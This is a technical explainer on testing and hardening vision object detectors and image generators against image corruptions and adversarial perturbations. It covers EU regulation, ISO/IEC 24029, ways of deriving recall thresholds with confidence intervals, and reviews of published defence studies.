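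Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the article without changing its wording. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that the technical standards for demonstrating compliance were not ready.

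Many inspection cameras will not fall under Article 15. Under the Omnibus, AI that only handles non-safety aspects of quality control is not a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A detector that looks for scratches on phone cases is clearly not a safety component, but one that looks for cracks in the bolts of a passenger lift is harder to classify. A missed crack could injure someone, but the Act also defines a safety component as part of a product or of an AI system, and the inspection camera does not become part of the lift. A manufacturer in this position needs legal advice.

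A detector that stops a circular saw when a hand comes near the blade has a safety function, but the Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

The rest of the Machinery Regulation applies sooner, and companies must comply by 20 January 2027, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Stay safe and get compliant*. The European Union's text requires control systems to withstand outside influences where appropriate, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" that could create a hazard. An attack with public code is hard to call unforeseeable, so a manufacturer that doesn't test for it should record why. The regulation also requires protection against "corruption" of safety-critical software and data, but there the word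 means tampering or accidental damage, not image corruptions such as fog or blur.

According to a summary by the European Parliament, the machinery that needs an outside assessor includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is unclear whether this covers a YOLO detector whose weights stay fixed after delivery.

### What the standards add

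*Robustness Assessment of AI-Based 2D Object Detection Systems* (Wozniak, Segura and Mazo, 2024) describes ISO/IEC 24029, the international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which are attempts to prove mathematically how a network behaves. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still in development in April 2024.

Part 1 defines robustness as the ability to keep the same level of performance under any circumstances. No detector in the published tests would meet a literal reading of this definition, since all of them lost accuracy on badly degraded images. Wozniak and colleagues relax the definition by allowing a larger loss when the images differ more from normal ones. They also find that standards and guidelines of this kind are often too general to help a tester choose a method.

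Two other documents often appear in industrial test plans. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, and developers who follow it derive the AI's safety requirements from the vehicle's. The adversarial machine learning taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, provides shared names for attacks and classifies them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It helps fill in the "attacker" row of a test plan, but it is voluntary and contains no pass mark.

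| Document | Main requirement or content | What the maker decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | "appropriate" robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems | the metric, the intensity and the pass mark |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | control systems that withstand foreseeable malicious attempts | which attempts are foreseeable, and the proof |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | definitions and methods for assessing neural networks | the conditions and the acceptable loss |
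| ISO/PAS 8800 | safety requirements for AI in road vehicles | the numbers, derived from the vehicle's hazards |
| NIST taxonomy | names and categories for attacks | whether to test, and what counts as a pass |

### From harm to a recall floor

Consider an invented line that makes 20,000 bolts a day, of which 0.5%, or 100, have cracks. The customer accepts an average of at most 250 cracked bolts per million, which is 5 a day. The detector may therefore miss 5 of the 100 cracked bolts, and its recall must be at least 95%. In general,

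minimum recall = 1 − M / (N · q)

where M is the tolerable number of misses, N the number of parts and q the share of parts with a defect. If a bad batch of steel doubles the share of cracked bolts to 1%, the minimum rises to 97.5%. The factory should therefore use the highest defect rate it expects, or stop the line when the rate goes above the one it used.

A detector with a recall of exactly 95% would average 5 misses a day, but chance alone would produce more than 5 on about 38% of days. If the customer tolerated more than 5 misses on only 1% of days, the detector would need a recall of about 98.2%.

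If a single missed cracked bolt could kill someone, a limit that allows a few misses a day is unsuitable, and the factory needs a second check. Two checks that each miss 5% of cracks would together miss only 0.25% if their errors were independent. But two YOLO models given the same blurred image will tend to miss the same cracks, so an ultrasonic test would be a better second check than another network.

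The tester should measure recall at the confidence cut-off the factory uses, here 0.25, and count bolts instead of bounding boxes. A bolt with three cracks is one part to reject, so finding two of them is enough if the machine throws the bolt away.

The pass threshold also has to limit false rejections, because a detector that rejects every bolt has a recall of 100%. The line makes 19,900 good bolts a day. If the inspectors have time to recheck 200 of them, the detector can wrongly reject at most about 1% of good bolts. The tester has to check both limits at the same cut-off, because lowering the cut-off to 0.10 might raise recall enough to pass but produce more false alarms than the inspectors can recheck.

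### The conditions in which the floor applies

The floor is useful only if the test images resemble the worst the site can produce, so the tester should take noise, blur and lighting from measurements on the line. Suppose the measurements and tests give these results:

| Condition | Share of working time | Recall | Misses per 100 cracked bolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lamps | 90% | 98% | 2 |
| Old lamps | 8% | 93% | 7 |
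| Old lamps and a shaking camera | 2% | 70% | 30 |

Recall weighted by working time is 97.0%, which is above the required minimum. But if the camera shakes for a whole day, 30 cracked bolts pass inspection, six times the allowance. A customer who counts defects over a year might accept this, but one who assembles each day's delivery separately would not. It is safer to require 95% recall in every condition, or to stop the line automatically in any condition that fails.

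For attacks, the range of intensities depends on who has access to the image. Someone who can alter the video stream could use any intensity, including those above 8/255. The intensities in the test plan are useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but unlike a lamp's lowest brightness, they aren't physical limits.

### How many cracked bolts to test

Suppose the detector finds 388 of 400 cracked bolts in the test, a recall of 97%. This looks like a pass, but another 400 bolts would give a slightly different result. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion, is

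( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p is the measured recall, n is the number of cracked bolts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 388 out of 400, the interval runs from 94.8% to 98.3%. Since the lower end is below 95%, the test has not shown that the detector meets the floor. One fewer miss would have raised the lower end to 95.1%.

The choice of interval can decide whether a borderline result passes. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the uncertainty at each end, so its lower end is a stricter test than a one-sided 95% limit. With the one-sided limit, which uses z = 1.645, a score of 388 out of 400 has a lower limit of 95.3% and passes. Either rule is defensible, but the tester must choose one before seeing the results.

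A small test can also fail a good detector. The next table uses the stricter rule. It shows the maximum number of misses allowed and the chance that a detector with a true recall of 97% passes.

| Cracked bolts tested | Most misses allowed | Measured recall at that limit | Chance of passing if true recall is 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 200 | 3 | 98.5% | 15% |
| 400 | 11 | 97.3% | 46% |
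| 800 | 27 | 96.6% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 36 | 96.4% | 88% |
| 1,600 | 62 | 96.1% | 98% |

With 400 bolts, a detector that actually meets the requirement fails the test more often than it passes. A thousand bolts is more reasonable. A detector with 99% recall would need far fewer, because its recall is further above the required minimum.

For very rare failures, a test with no misses is the simplest to interpret. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. At m = 1% and n = 299, this chance is just under 5%, so 299 trials without a miss support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a miss rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without a miss. These figures are one-sided, and the stricter rule used for the bolts raises them to 368 and 3,688.

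All of these calculations assume independent trials. If a test set contains ten pictures of each of 40 bolts, the 400 pictures are not independent, because a detector that misses a crack in one picture will probably miss it in the others. A common correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of pictures per bolt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 400 pictures count as about 73 independent ones, and the lower end of the interval for a recall of 97% falls to about 90%. Using bolts from a single batch of steel can cause the same problem.

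The source of the cracked bolts matters as much as their number. Bolts that the current detector rejected are the easiest to collect, but a test made only from them leaves out the cracks that the detector misses. Searching the accepted bolts for missed cracks is slow, since at 95% recall only about one accepted bolt in 4,000 is cracked. The practical choice is to inspect every bolt with a second method for a while, although finding the 1,000 cracked bolts that the line produces in ten days requires examining all 200,000. Making artificial cracks is quicker, but a detector may find a clean saw cut more easily than a natural hairline crack.

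### Why an attack result is not a failure rate

In a corruption test, the tester can randomly sample both the bolts and the noise or blur in the proportions found at the site. The share of cracks the detector misses then estimates its future miss rate, and the Wilson interval gives the uncertainty in that estimate. If the miss rate is 3%, the factory can expect about 3 misses per 100 cracked bolts as long as conditions stay the same.

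An attack searches each picture for a perturbation that hides the crack, rather than sampling the perturbations that occur at the site. The result depends on the loss, the number of steps and the starting points. If PGD hides 20% of cracks at 2/255, the factory can't expect to miss 20% of its cracked bolts. It will miss almost none because of attacks if nobody attacks the line, and many more if someone uses a better attack.

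A result under attack still has a sampling error. If the attack fails on all 299 randomly chosen bolts, the tester can state with 95% confidence that this attack, with these settings, would succeed on fewer than 1% of such bolts. The statement covers other bolts but not other attacks. In symbols, for the same set of bolts and the same ε,

recall under the worst possible perturbation ≤ recall under the attack tested

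because the attack tries only some of the permitted perturbations. A successful attack can therefore prove that a detector is below a floor, while an unsuccessful one cannot prove that it is above. Only a mathematical proof of the kind that Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 covers could do that, and proofs are hard to obtain for networks as large as a modern YOLO model.

Testing with random noise cannot replace testing with projected gradient descent (PGD) under the same perturbation limit, because a detector may find a crack in all 2,995 noisy copies of a picture and still miss it under PGD.

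A factory can still set a minimum score under attack, as long as it names the attack in the same sentence. It might require the detector to find at least 95% of cracked bolts under TOG's vanishing loss, with 20 steps and three random starts, at 2/255. An ordinary YOLO detector could well fail, given how badly YOLOv3 did at about 8/255. If the detector fails, the factory can block attackers' access to the pixels, for example by encrypting the video stream, and test that protection separately. The failed result should stay in the test report because it shows what would happen if the protection broke down.

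### Thresholds in three applied studies

Published applications set very different pass thresholds. Wozniak and colleagues developed their method on two systems. The first, from the French company Lacroix, detects vehicles and pedestrians at road junctions. The second is a YOLOv5 model that finds lesions in CT scans. The testing company Kereval built it to demonstrate its expertise, and it has no real-world application.

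The tester first lists the unusual conditions that the system may meet and how often each occurs. For the scans, Wozniak and colleagues assumed that 20% would have shifted lines of pixels, 15% would have altered contrast and 10% would have motion blur, along with five other faults. The tester scores each condition from 1 to 5 for exposure, likelihood and severity, then multiplies the three scores. A road camera with a very slow shutter scored 1 × 2 × 5 = 10, because the fault is unlikely but could contribute to accidents.

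The tester then applies the faults to the test images, measures how far these are from the originals, and compares the change in performance with an allowed change. For the CT scans, Wozniak and colleagues used a structural similarity measure for the distance d. They relied on a domain expert to choose the distance at which a person would begin to have serious difficulty, which was 0.25:

allowed change = 0.01 if d ≤ 0.25, and d otherwise

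The degraded scans had a distance of only 0.154, so the limit was 0.01. The detector failed on every score.

| Score | Original scans | Degraded scans | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.564 | 0.498 | 0.066 |
| Recall | 0.510 | 0.384 | 0.126 |
| AP | 0.340 | 0.246 | 0.094 |

Linking the threshold to human vision is sensible, since a fault that hardly bothers a radiologist should hardly affect the detector. But the formula has a serious flaw, because the change it allows jumps from 0.01 at a distance of 0.25 to 0.26 at a distance of 0.26. The detector's loss of 0.126 in recall would have passed if the scans had been slightly worse than the cut-off and the loss had stayed the same. A tester who uses this method should choose an allowance that rises gradually from 0.01.

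The rule also limits only how much performance changes under perturbation. The detector missed 49% of lesions on the original scans, and if it missed 49% in all conditions, it would count as perfectly robust. This may be tolerable if a radiologist also reads every scan. Wozniak and colleagues note that an expert can review any scan, although they designed the test to cover use without human supervision. On the bolt line, nobody checks the detector's results, so the line needs the 95% floor, and a limit on the change can serve at most as an early warning.

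A limit of 0.01 is also hard to verify. The test set had about 1,600 images, and if each contained one lesion, a recall of 0.51 would have a margin of error of about 0.024. Testing the same scans with and without the faults cancels some of this error, but a measured change of 0.012 would still be weak evidence of a failure. The actual changes were large enough that this uncertainty did not matter.

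Wozniak and colleagues discussed the method with five engineers and testers from Kereval. Three said that choosing a threshold was difficult in their current work. Some had avoided setting one in similar projects by making the images steadily worse, as in a load test. Four of the five thought the method could help to set thresholds and choose image changes. One of the researchers also worked at Kereval, so the participants' approval of the method is weaker evidence than their reports of difficulty.

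Chuprov, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Are Industrial ML Image Classifiers Robust to Withstand Adversarial Attacks on Videos?*, tested Amazon's Rekognition service on 25 dash-cam videos, each 8 to 10 seconds long. They turned random pixels white and measured how well the service recognised traffic lights and road signs. The method does not search for harmful pixels, so it is a corruption test, although they call it an adversarial attack.

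With 2% of pixels changed, the service's confidence fell by about 10% on average. Chuprov and colleagues stopped at 15% of pixels because more noise pushed the confidence below 50%, which they considered impractical for use. They don't base the 50% cutoff on any harm on the road. A driver-assistance system might need to act on a possible red light at 30% confidence, while a system that counts signs for a map could wait for 90%.

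Chuprov and colleagues' own results show why confidence is a poor pass mark. They chose videos in which the service was more than 90% confident about each object of interest. Even without noise, it correctly detected traffic lights at only 82.2% of the time points they counted and road signs at 61.4%. With heavier noise, these rates fell to 51.9% and 11.3%. The rates only approximate recall, because the researchers divided by all the time points at which the service detected any object, and some of those may have had no traffic light or sign in view. A tester would need to label every frame to find out how many lights and signs the service missed.

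In *ThermoCAPTCHA*, Paul, Hossen and Hei (2026) propose replacing the puzzles that websites use to block bots with a picture from a thermal camera, which a YOLOv4-tiny model checks for a live person. They attacked the model with FGSM on 20 pictures, 10 of which showed people.

| ε | Wrong decisions out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 16 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that thermal patterns have strong intrinsic robustness. If their pixel scale runs from 0 to 1, which they do not state, a perturbation of 0.10 would be 25.5 out of 255, which is large. But zero errors in 20 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to 13.9%, or up to 26% for the ten pictures of people alone. Supporting an error rate below 1% would require nearly 15 times as many pictures, and the result would apply only to FGSM. The obvious next test would be a many-step attack,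 which they do not report.

They also argue that the larger perturbations are infeasible during a live thermal capture. This is reasonable for someone standing in front of the camera with a heated object, but in their design the user's own computer takes the picture and signs it with the user's key. Someone who controlled that computer could probably alter the picture before signing it, and the physics of the camera would not limit the perturbation. A threshold based on the perturbations a site can produce has to consider every point at which the image can change.

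The result on clean pictures also has a wide margin of error. The model was right on 116 of 120 pictures, or 96.7%, with a confidence interval from 91.7% to 98.7%. A website would also need separate limits for the two kinds of error, because turning away a person and letting in a bot have different consequences.

### A threshold for a generator

A generator's pass threshold should depend on what its images are used for. The 0.05 limit on output error that many face-editing studies use doesn't show whether a car has vanished from a street scene. The day-to-night generator supplies training images for a vehicle detector, so the important figure is how many vehicles that detector later misses on real roads.

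As with the cracked-bolt generator, the tester can train one detector with clean generated pictures and another with perturbed ones, then run both on the same real night pictures. Suppose the pictures contain 1,000 vehicles, of which the first detector finds 30 that the second misses, and the second finds 20 that the first misses. The perturbed training data have then cost one percentage point of recall. The 95% interval for this difference depends mainly on the 50 vehicles on which the detectors disagree:

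0.010 ± 1.96 · √( 50 − 10²/1000 ) / 1000

The interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.4 points. If the company can tolerate a loss of 2 points, this test has not shown that the generator passes, even though the measured loss is 1 point. The interval also leaves out the variation between training runs.

Training detectors for every version of the generator is expensive. Once a company knows roughly what share of vehicles can go missing before its detector suffers, it can use a cheaper check for routine releases. For a limit of 1%, the tester could take 299 street photographs, apply the worst lighting and noise expected from the supplier's cameras, and pick one vehicle at random in each before generating the night pictures. If all 299 vehicles appear in the night pictures, the result supports a loss rate below 1%. Using one vehicle per photograph keeps the trials independent,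 since a generator that erases one car from a dark street may erase the whole row.

The same approach works for a generator whose images people view directly. For virtual tissue stains, the threshold would be a limit on how many diagnoses change when pathologists read the perturbed stain instead of the normal one. The hospital would have to set this limit separately for each disease, because overlooking a tumour does more harm than ordering an unnecessary second test.

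## Hardening a model and testing it again

Engineers may be able to address a failed test with new lamps or an encrypted video stream. Otherwise, they have to change the model or how it processes images. Any such change produces a new detector, so the old test results no longer apply.

### Training on attacked images

The most common remedy is adversarial training, which Li and colleagues write as

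min over θ: E[ max over δ: L(x + δ, θ, y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner part is the attacker's optimization problem, and E is the average over the training images. For each batch, the training software computes perturbations against the current weights θ, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The weights change after every batch, so the software has to compute new perturbations each time. With a ten-step PGD attack, one update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

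Li and colleagues reduced this computation with FreeAT, which uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. They also started from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet and changed its weights slowly. The table shows mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for Faster R-CNN on VOC photographs. The attacks took 20 PGD steps at 8/255 and used each hardened detector's own weights.

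| Training | Clean | Attack on class scores | Attack on box positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial, hardened backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

Even the best version lost 10.7 points on clean images and more than half of its remaining score under the attack on class scores. The backbone mattered more than the rest of the detector. On COCO at 4/255, three detectors with different heads and the same hardened backbone all scored between 25 and 28, while a better backbone raised Faster R-CNN from 25.5 to 32.4. None of these detectors was a YOLO model. Small objects remained a weakness, with 5 to 7 mAP under attack on the stricter COCO measure, which suggests that fine cracks would also be hard to detect.

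Winter and colleagues tried an approach that takes less computation. They prepared attacked versions of the VOC2007 training photographs, then trained YOLOv3 on this fixed set for 50 epochs. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The OSFD attack, computed here on YOLOv3, distorts backbone features, while CAA and EBAD change the predicted labels.

| Training images | Clean | CAA, ε = 10 | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD |
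|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.8 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean photographs | 75.8 | 28.0 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.9 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0 | 73.7 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on OSFD images raised the detector's score under OSFD from 6.6 to 69.1 and lowered its score on clean images by only 2.3 points. It also left the detector weaker against EBAD at ε = 50, but replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD ones largely closed that gap. Winter and colleagues conclude that the best training set combines strong attacks that have different aims.

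They also recommend attacking every training image instead of leaving some clean, but the evidence for this depends on the attack. When they cut the share of CAA images to 25%, the score under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0. With OSFD images, a 25% share still gave 64.1 under OSFD and a slightly better score on clean images, 74.1.

### Old attacks on a new detector

These results look far better than those of Li and colleagues, probably because the hardened detectors were tested with perturbations computed before the hardening. Winter and colleagues write that they used "the same set of attacks" as in their earlier benchmark. They do not say that they recomputed the perturbations on the hardened weights, and their numbers suggest that they did not.

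The OSFD-trained detector scored 73.9 on CAA images at ε = 10 and 73.5 on clean ones. The 0.4-point gap could be chance, but the EBAD-trained detector shows the same pattern, with 68.7 on clean images, 69.4 on CAA images and 70.0 on EBAD images at ε = 10. An effective fresh attack would lower the score. If a detector had trained only on attacked photographs, it could well score slightly higher on other attacked photographs than on clean ones.

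Comparing the two sources of OSFD images gives stronger evidence. Before hardening, the detector scored 6.6 mAP on OSFD images computed on YOLOv3 and 22.4 on those computed on Faster R-CNN. After training on OSFD images, it scored 69.1 and 69.8. If the YOLOv3 attack had used the hardened weights, it should still have lowered the score clearly more than an attack computed on a different model.

Further training on clean photographs also raised the score under EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues explain that this training made the detector better suited to the VOC test photographs. Another likely reason is that any further training changes the weights, so perturbations made for the old weights no longer fit the model.

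It is possible that they did recompute the attacks and that gradient masking made them fail. In that case too, 69.1 would not be a worst-case score. For a perturbation δ_old computed on the old weights,

L(x + δ_old, θ_new) ≤ max over δ of L(x + δ, θ_new)

as long as both sides use the same limit on δ. The left side is a transfer attack from the detector's earlier version. The score of 69.1 is therefore useful for a company that hardens a public model and keeps the new weights secret, because an outsider would have only the old ones. It says little about an intruder who copies the hardened weights.

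### Repeated rounds of patches and training

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) made a patch that hides people from YOLOv10, trained the detector on images containing the patch, made a new patch against the hardened detector, and repeated the cycle for several rounds. In each round, they also made four test patches that the detector had not seen in training. The patches attacked both of YOLOv10's heads.

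Every hardened detector did better than the original against the first round's patches, but patches from later rounds were more damaging on average. In the simplest version of the experiment, with one training patch per round, patches lowered average precision for people by about 10 points more than plain grey squares did. The hardened detectors scored 58 or 59 on clean images, almost as high as the original, so a test without patches would not have revealed the problem.

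Detectors trained only on the newest patches also became worse at handling patches from the previous round. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set solved this. Hardening still restored only part of the lost performance, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough against such patches.

Some of the remaining loss may come from a change in patch size. The patches measured 75–90% of the shorter side of a person's box in training but 50% in the main test. Bayer and colleagues warn that such differences could affect the results. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to make on a fast graphics card, so five rounds with four test patches each would take about 70 hours, not counting detector training.

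*ARMOR* (2026) also tests defences against patches designed to get past them, using a YOLOv3 model that finds cars in aerial images. In its sample images, all detections with the other defences fell below the confidence cut-off of 0.50, while the model with ARMOR still found cars with an average confidence of 0.62. All 843 images come from one video of a side street, with the first 780 used for training and the last 63 for testing, so the result may not hold for another street.

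For the bolt detector, the tester should recompute the attack on the hardened weights at the same intensities as before, taking the gradient through any new preprocessing step. At least one attack should use a loss that the training did not. The test should use new cracked bolts, since the engineers chose the remedy after seeing the failures on the old ones. The old attacked images are still useful as a quick check, because if the detector fails on them, the tester doesn't need to compute a new attack to show that it is weak.

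A good control is a second copy of the detector, trained for equally long on clean images. Running new attacks against both copies shows how much the adversarial images contributed. The tester also has to repeat the clean and corruption tests. If hardening lowered clean recall from 97% to 94%, the detector would fall below the factory's 95% minimum even if nobody ever attacked it.

### Limiting how much the network can amplify

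Adversarial training depends on the attacks in the training set. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, instead limit how strongly the network can react to any change in its input. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

for every image and every perturbation. The constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that can each double a perturbation could enlarge it 1,024 times, while ten layers with a limit of 1 cannot enlarge it at all. LipSSD applies such limits to most of an SSD detector, apart from the part that predicts box positions. A looser version, SLipSSD, gives up some robustness for better clean accuracy.

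The table shows mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on clean images and under TOG's vanishing attack.

| Images and L2 limit | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC photographs, 3.0 | 78.7 → 2.2 | 65.1 → 19.5 | 56.6 → 37.4 |
| KITTI driving scenes, 1.0 | 79.8 → 32.7 | 80.0 → 76.3 | 76.8 → 75.9 |
| LARD airport runways, 1.0 | 95.1 → 16.0 | 95.4 → 24.4 | 94.8 → 47.7 |

Making LipSSD robust lowered its clean mAP by 22 points on VOC, but by at most 3 on the driving and runway images, perhaps because those tasks have few classes. The drop may be closer to 3 points than to 22 in a factory that looks for one or two kinds of defect, though nobody has tested LipSSD in one.

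The attacks were very small. The driving images measured 1024 by 1024 pixels, so a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.0, spread evenly over all the values, changes each one by 0.14 levels out of 255. Saving the image would erase a change that small, although an attack can concentrate the change on fewer pixels. A perturbation of 8/255 at every value would have an L2 norm of about 56. With the limit raised to 3.0, LipSSD still scored 64.9 mAP on the driving images and SSD only 1.6, but these results do not show how either model would perform at 8/255.

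The method also works alongside adversarial training. After adversarial training on VOC, with an L2 limit of 5.0, SSD scored 38.4 under TOG's mislabelling attack and SLipSSD scored 53.7. SLipSSD did slightly worse than SSD on the two attacks used in training. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD, but the finished detector runs at normal speed. A YOLO user would have to change detectors, because Lébé and colleagues found some of YOLO's building blocks harder to limit. The method also rules out ordinary pre-trained weights, which a factory with few images may need.

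### Cleaning the image or adding noise in training

Putting a denoiser in front of a detector doesn't require retraining the detector. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, as the denoiser. They tested it with YOLOv5 on 999 COCO photographs of vehicles with added Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern.

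| Images | mAP50-95 | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28.9 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| With Perlin noise | 16.4 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| With noise, after the autoencoder | 17.0 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

The autoencoder recovered 0.6 of the 12.5 points lost on the main score, and the boxes became less precise. One reason may be that it trained only on clean images, so it learned to reproduce images rather than remove noise. Song and colleagues give no score for clean images passed through the autoencoder, so its effect on detection in clean images is unknown. The experiment is closer to a corruption test than an attack because the noise pattern did not come from the detector's gradients. An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can compute gradients through it, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this case.

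At the ESANN conference in 2025, García, García and colleagues presented *Improving Robustness of Defect Detection models using Adversarial-based Data Augmentation*. They trained YOLOv8 to find defects in laser welds, using 5,000 images from a real production process. To harden the model, they made adversarial examples that hid the defects, added random noise to these examples and put them into the training set. On clean test images, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 0.84 to 0.86. On corrupted images, it rose by 0.02 to 0.04 at each of the five severities.

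Most of this gain seems to come from the random noise. Adversarial examples without noise lowered the clean score to 0.82 and improved the corruption scores by at most 0.01. García and colleagues did not test noise alone, which would require much less computation. The differences are also close to the smallest the measurement can detect, since the ordinary detector scored higher on mildly corrupted images (0.85) than on clean ones (0.84). The study supports the method as a modest aid against poor images, but it gives no evidence about attackers because García and colleagues did not attack the retrained detector.

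### A guarantee and its price

A certified defence proves that no perturbation below a stated size can change a result by more than a stated amount. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a defence for object detectors, called median smoothing. It adds different random noise to each of 2,000 copies of an image, denoises the copies and runs the detector on each. It then matches up the boxes across copies and takes the median of each coordinate.

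An attacker can shift this median only so far. For noise with standard deviation σ and any perturbation with an L2 below ε, the median stays between two percentiles of the original results:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so each coordinate stays between roughly the 7th and the 93rd percentile. A box counts as certified if its class cannot change and if even the worst box within these bounds has an IoU of more than 0.5 with the true one. Because the method estimates the percentiles from samples, each bound holds with 99.999% confidence and not with certainty.

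With YOLOv3 on COCO, smoothing lowered the clean mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 48.7 to 32.0. The certified mAP, a lower bound on the score under any permitted perturbation, was 4.2. The guarantee also covers only very small perturbations, with an L2 norm of at most 0.36. Turning one black pixel white has an L2 norm of 1.7, so the guarantee does not cover that change, a patch, or a change of 8/255 everywhere.

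The smoothed detector is probably more robust than 4.2 suggests. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it within the limit, recall fell by only 1.1%. But their attack estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might reduce recall further.

The method is too slow for most production lines, because at 5 milliseconds per run, 2,000 runs take 10 seconds per image. Later work has certified faster detectors only for narrow tasks. Lébé and colleagues cite a modified YOLOv2 from 2025 that finds runways in crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

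### Hardening a GAN

Ruiz and colleagues adapted adversarial training to generators in 2020. In their simpler version, the generator receives perturbed photographs during training, while the discriminator still sees ordinary real ones. In the fuller version, the discriminator's images contain perturbations too:

E[log D(x + η₁)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x + η₂, c) + η₃))]

Here c is the editing instruction, and η₁, η₂ and η₃ are separate perturbations. The researchers trained the face editor StarGAN this way with ten-step PGD at ε = 0.1, then attacked it at ε = 0.05, which is probably 6.4 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Some versions also blurred the input, and the attack computed its gradients through the blur.

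| Defence | Disrupted, one step | Disrupted, ten steps | Average error, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.981 |
| Blur | 37.6% | 89.2% | 0.133 |
| Generator training | 15.6% | 95.2% | 0.186 |
| Generator and discriminator training | 17.2% | 87.6% | 0.136 |
| Generator and discriminator training, with blur | 10.4% | 37.2% | 0.062 |

The one-step attack again greatly understated the damage. A ten-step attack still disrupted nearly nine in ten outputs after training alone, although the average damage fell by 86%. Adding blur helped much more. More steps would probably raise the disruption rates again, as they did for GANimation in the same paper.

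The comparison does not show how well the hardened generator edits clean photographs. A generator that hardly changes its input would also have a low error under attack, so a retest should measure both edit quality on clean images and the disruption rate.

Later research on these face editors has mostly focused on stronger perturbations for protecting photographs. An engineer with a day-to-night generator wants it to resist perturbations instead, and can adapt the training to prevent vehicles from disappearing from the night picture. The inner attack would search for perturbations that remove vehicles, and the outer step would train the generator to keep them. The retest then needs a different vehicle detector from the one used in training, because the generator may learn to draw cars that the training detector recognises but a person would not.
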